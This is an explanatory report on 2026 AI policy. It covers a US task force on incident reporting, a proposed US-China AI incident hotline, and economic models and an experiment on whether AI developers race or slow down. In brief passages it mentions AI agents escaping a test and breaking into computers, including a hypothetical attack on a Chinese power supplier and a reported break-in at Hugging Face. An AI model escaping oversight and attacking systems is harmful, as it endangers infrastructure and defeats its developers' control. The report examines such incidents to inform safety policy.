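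According to media reports, the Super Intelligence Force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes a narrower task of reviewing how companies now report incidents and using the government's existing powers to improve its response. The White House had not published enough detail about the Force to show which version is right.

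Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Clayton's priorities may also limit what the task force proposes. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", the belief that makes racing attractive.

### A channel for incidents

The United States and China reached their own agreement a few days before the Accord. After Trump met Xi in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

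The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not include those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

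The next exchange was due in November, when Trump and Xi were both attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. They met there and also held the first three-way summit of American, Chinese and Russian leaders, with Vladimir Putin. The written introduction to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), by the National Committee on United States-China Relations, an American non-profit, mentions no new agreement on AI. Officials may have made progress in private. The timing was poor, since the United States had issued its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies two days before the summit opened. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

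### What an alert would need

If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese electricity supplier's computers, Chinese officials could trace the attack to the United States but could not see that nobody had ordered it. They might mistake it for a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake in an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A warning from Washington could prevent it if the two governments had settled some practical matters beforehand.

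They would need a threshold for sending a warning. A 1971 agreement required Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. AI has no equally obvious event to trigger a warning. Companies deal with small failures all the time, and a government that reported every one would make the serious cases hard to spot and reveal a great deal about its industry. One workable threshold would be an AI system acting outside its developer's control on computers in another country. This threshold depends on what the system has done, so the sender would not have to reveal how capable the system is.

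The channel also needs people on duty at both ends who can reach those who need to know. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was no threat. From 1988 the superpowers had centres, staffed day and night, to exchange notices about missiles. An AI centre would need staff who could understand a technical report within minutes. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would run the channel.

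A hotline also depends on the company discovering the incident and telling the government. OpenAI took four days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents, and even an excellent hotline would have been no use during that time. California requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but a warning to China would have to come from the federal government. The reporting duty that the Super Intelligence Force may consider therefore matters for the hotline with China as well as for domestic safety.

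Finally, the other side has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. At first, each side could commit only to confirming within an hour that it has received a warning and naming an official to deal with it.

The victim might answer a warning without believing it, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also call it an accident. The sender could make its warning more believable by including details that the victim could check immediately and use to defend itself, such as the internet addresses the agents are using and the flaw they are exploiting. The sender might hesitate to reveal a flaw that its own spies were using, so the two sides would do better to agree on the minimum contents of a warning before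 they need one.

### What rivals can share

Sharing safety research with a rival may make the rival's AI more capable, reveal secrets, or give the rival's researchers access they could abuse. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared areas of research by these risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and concluded that work on verification and on shared protocols was among the more suitable for cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise thinks the United States and China could begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

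The United States and China can discuss some subjects while sharing almost no technical information. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to describe any model or weapon to reach this agreement, but neither could check the other's compliance. Bessent's item on human authority could extend the same idea to other decisions, such as launching a cyberattack.

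Governments could share advice on how to keep AI agents from escaping during a test, how long to test, or how to word an incident report, because a careless rival endangers everyone. Sharing test questions would be riskier, because a question that checks whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also show a reader which steps are difficult.

Methods for making models obey are the hardest case, because they also make a model more useful to an army. Research on verification avoids much of this difficulty, because a sealed device that records how much computing a data centre has done doesn't make anyone's model better. Engineers from both countries would also have to examine the device together, because neither government would trust one that only the other had built.

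## What newer models and experiments say about slowing down, 2026

The White House Accord and the agreement with China left every company free to choose its own speed. In 2026, several economists and philosophers studied when developers or states would slow down out of self-interest. Their answers depend mostly on who bears the danger and on what rivals can see of each other's work.

### Who bears the danger

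Suppose two companies are developing the same technology. Speeding up earns a company an extra 3 but adds two percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would cost each company 100. Its own expected cost rises by 2, so it gains 1. But its rival's expected cost also rises by 2, so the two companies together lose 1. If both speed up, each earns 3 and bears an expected cost of 4, which leaves both worse off than if neither had.

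This conflict arises only at some levels of risk. If the extra speed added less than 1.5 points, the joint loss would be below 3 and the companies together would gain from it. Above 3 points, a company's own loss would exceed what it earned, so it would hold back without any agreement. Between 1.5 and 3 points, each company speeds up against their joint interest. If a disaster also caused the public a loss of 1,000, the first limit would fall from 1.5 to 0.25 points, and extra speed would do more harm than good above that level.

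If the company takes the 3 from its rival, for instance by winning over its customers, the two companies together gain nothing from speed, and any added risk leaves them worse off.

### Few developers or many

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. Each company makes this choice once, so it cannot react to what its rivals do later.

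When more companies share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

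Suppose, for illustration, that a working AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a disaster costs every company 100, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Even the winner then expects to lose 20, because its expected gain is 40 and its expected loss is 60. But a company that drops out while three others continue still expects to lose 60. If it stays in, it has a one in four chance of winning, which adds 10 on average and reduces its expected loss to 50.

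Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it can still lower the risk because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but past the critical number of companies it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions. They also expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to going slower. That condition is hard to meet, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause within three years of making it.

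The result about the number of developers depends on their sharing a fixed pool of resources. A new developer may bring its own investors and chips, and so add to the industry's total.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why stopping together is so hard.

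In one model, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both have stopped. They then keep the profits from what they have built. A disaster before then ends both companies' profits.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. Suppose another month of development would add 3 per cent to a company's profits if its rival stood still, but carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster. It is then worthwhile to continue. Once the monthly risk reaches 3 per cent, a company can safely stop, because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue alone. The two may stop sooner, though not before a monopolist would.

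Slow detection can remove that limit. If one company stops and its rival takes too long to find out, the company that stopped falls behind while the rival keeps adding to the danger. Both may therefore keep going forever, which makes disaster certain in the long run. With faster detection both do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they overshoot the limit, though by less as detection improves.

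Trust matters too, since a company may suspect its rival will never stop, whatever the risk. The race always ends in disaster when trust is low, while two sensible companies almost always stop when trust is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Better monitoring can at first make things worse there, because waiting has less of a downside, so a company that would have stopped straight away may instead wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

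All this holds only if stopping is permanent, which makes it a very strong signal. The pauses of 2026 were much weaker signals. OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks, so a rival that had responded by stopping permanently would have made a mistake.

### Models that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, published in September 2026, lets each of two companies choose any speed at any time, including pausing and restarting. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle, and pacing means keeping to that limit.

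The outcome depends on the risk of going beyond the limit, which has three ranges like those in the first example. At low risk, the companies make more money by racing, even after allowing for disasters, and they cannot sustain a slower pace. At high risk, it no longer makes sense for a company to race forever, even if its rival does. Between these ranges, either racing or pacing can last.

In the middle range, this model differs from the simple example, in which both companies speed up. Each company can watch the other and respond, so one that paces can expect its rival to catch up and then pace as well, and both earn more than they would by racing. But if it believes the rival will race whatever happens, it would only lose its lead by slowing down. The same companies facing the same danger could therefore end up either pacing or racing, depending on what they expect of each other.

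Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only on release, some time after they are built, one company could secretly go at full speed in the meantime and keep its lead even after its rival found out and began to race. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a six-week lag lets a company that cheats gain the equivalent of three weeks' work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing fails in the low range however short the lag is, survives only up to a certain lag in the middle range, and can survive any lag in the high range.

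This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who could report on a model before its release. But the calculation assumes that a hidden model produces neither profit nor danger until it is released. A model can be dangerous while a company is still testing it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it can help build the next one. The danger would discourage some secret racing, but the help with research would make a secret lead more valuable.

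### How much the prize adds

Companies may race because they want income sooner, because others bear part of the danger, or because the winner gets a prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure each of these. Gan models three companies in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

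Each of the three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and cannot change it in response to the others. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up with time.

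Gan asks how large a reduction in danger, measured as total hazard over the whole period, would persuade a company to accept another month of delay. Three companies under a common rule would want a reduction of at least 0.25 per cent, to make up for receiving their money a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would want three times that reduction, or 0.75 per cent. The chance of losing the prize raises the required reduction by 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3 per cent.

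| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
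| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula to the 3.1 per cent share.)

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the prize lowers it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of that reduction. If the companies already counted all the danger they created, removing the prize would account for only 39 per cent. The prize matters more when companies ignore some of the danger, because a company that ignores two-thirds of it gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65 per cent of the reduction to the prize.

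These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are not estimates of what companies are doing. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to match. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though not for a takeoff at full speed.

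Contrary to the usual worry about openness, Gan finds that if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals would read the results. The model also considers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out people who would misuse the published research.

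### What Gan concludes about the Accord

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because each company has as much to gain from speed as before. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety research, or do it better. In his model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4 per cent.

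The improvement is smaller than it could be because safer companies race faster. In the 25 per cent case, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all they have left. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues had warned of the same effect among states.

Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from how he represents the Accord. He assumes that audits improve safety work but never delay an AI model's release, which is a fair reading of the text because it requires no such delay. If directors did hold back AI models that failed an audit, audits would also affect speed, and Gan's model would underestimate the Accord's effect.

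### Could states choose a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states. They may be level or far apart in the race, and neither is sure who would win. Unlike many earlier models, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

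In a simplified case with two equal states, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to get there first but runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above about 2.3. If its rival races, pausing is never better, because the state that pauses loses and still faces the same 15 per cent risk. Two states that both put C above 2.3 could agree to pause, but each would need to trust the other.

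The full model also includes the possibility that one state is far enough ahead to win while being careful. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both states then pause without needing to trust each other. If the harm would be lower, the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it. When the harm would be low and the two states are nearly level, both race. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier, as does some uncertainty about who could win.

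A moratorium isn't necessarily against a state's interests, but the argument depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite open letters and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence concerns the public, whereas officials such as Clayton stress the risk of not being first. Two of the paper's seven writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

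### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that the players calculate well. To test what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

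Each player earned 1 per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gave nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, which the players split if they tied.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings in a nine-round race:

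| A player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, like the rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe, like the rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The first may have failed partly because, as the table shows, one Unsafe round against a careful rival won the prize at only a 10 per cent risk, even with a 90 per cent maximum.

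The rival's last move mattered much more. In a level race, a participant who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the new hypotheses need to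 be tested in a repeat experiment that registers them in advance.

Online participants provide some evidence of how people react to a rival, which is relevant because people run companies and governments. But these players had small sums at stake and a few rounds, while an executive has colleagues, lawyers, a reputation and months to decide. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI or China would act. Every group also faced a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the shared hazard that is central to the models.

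### Where the models disagree

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect one company's credible restraint to slow its rivals. Gan finds a much weaker response. If one company cuts its research share almost to zero, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company could make its rivals speed up. In the experiment, people tended to match a careful rival. Records of how companies divided their computing power would help settle how strongly rivals respond, if they covered a time when one company slowed down for reasons of its own. August 2026 is a poor test because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had serious incidents.

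They also seem to disagree about openness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race could become more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities. In the moratorium model, uncertainty about who would win helps states to pause. Fudenberg and Koh, however, mostly find that companies need to see more of what their rivals are doing. Much of this disagreement disappears when knowledge of a rival's strength is separated from knowledge of whether it has slowed down. An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how good its models are. Now that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, researchers could compare how rivals respond to reports on capabilities and to reports on pace.

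Two models give opposite results on safety research. In Gan's model, progress on safety leads companies to race faster, while in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it makes pacing easier to sustain. Gan's companies always face some danger, and better safety research leaves less of it for a delay to remove. Fudenberg and Koh's companies face none if they stay within the limit, and faster safety research lets them grow more quickly without crossing it. If a company responded to a large advance in safety by moving computing power into capability research or shortening its tests, that would fit Gan's model. If it kept its tests and moved forward only as far as the advance allowed, that would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better.

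The number of developers is easier to study. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a new company draws on resources the others would have used, while in Gan's main model it brings its own. Both find that danger increases with the number of companies. But Gan finds that if each new company adds a danger of its own, the others may put less into research, though the total risk still rises in his examples. Data on who buys chips, and on how established companies respond to a well-funded competitor, could show which assumption about resources is closer to the truth.

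Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges depend on how dangerous the companies themselves think their work is, which is the hardest thing to observe. A company that privately thinks the risk is low will race no matter what it can see of its rivals. One that puts the risk in the middle range should be willing to slow down once it can confirm that others have. If companies had reliable proof that their rivals had slowed down but still went at full speed themselves, lack of trust would no longer explain the race. They would more likely be racing because they expected to profit from it while the public bore most of the risk.
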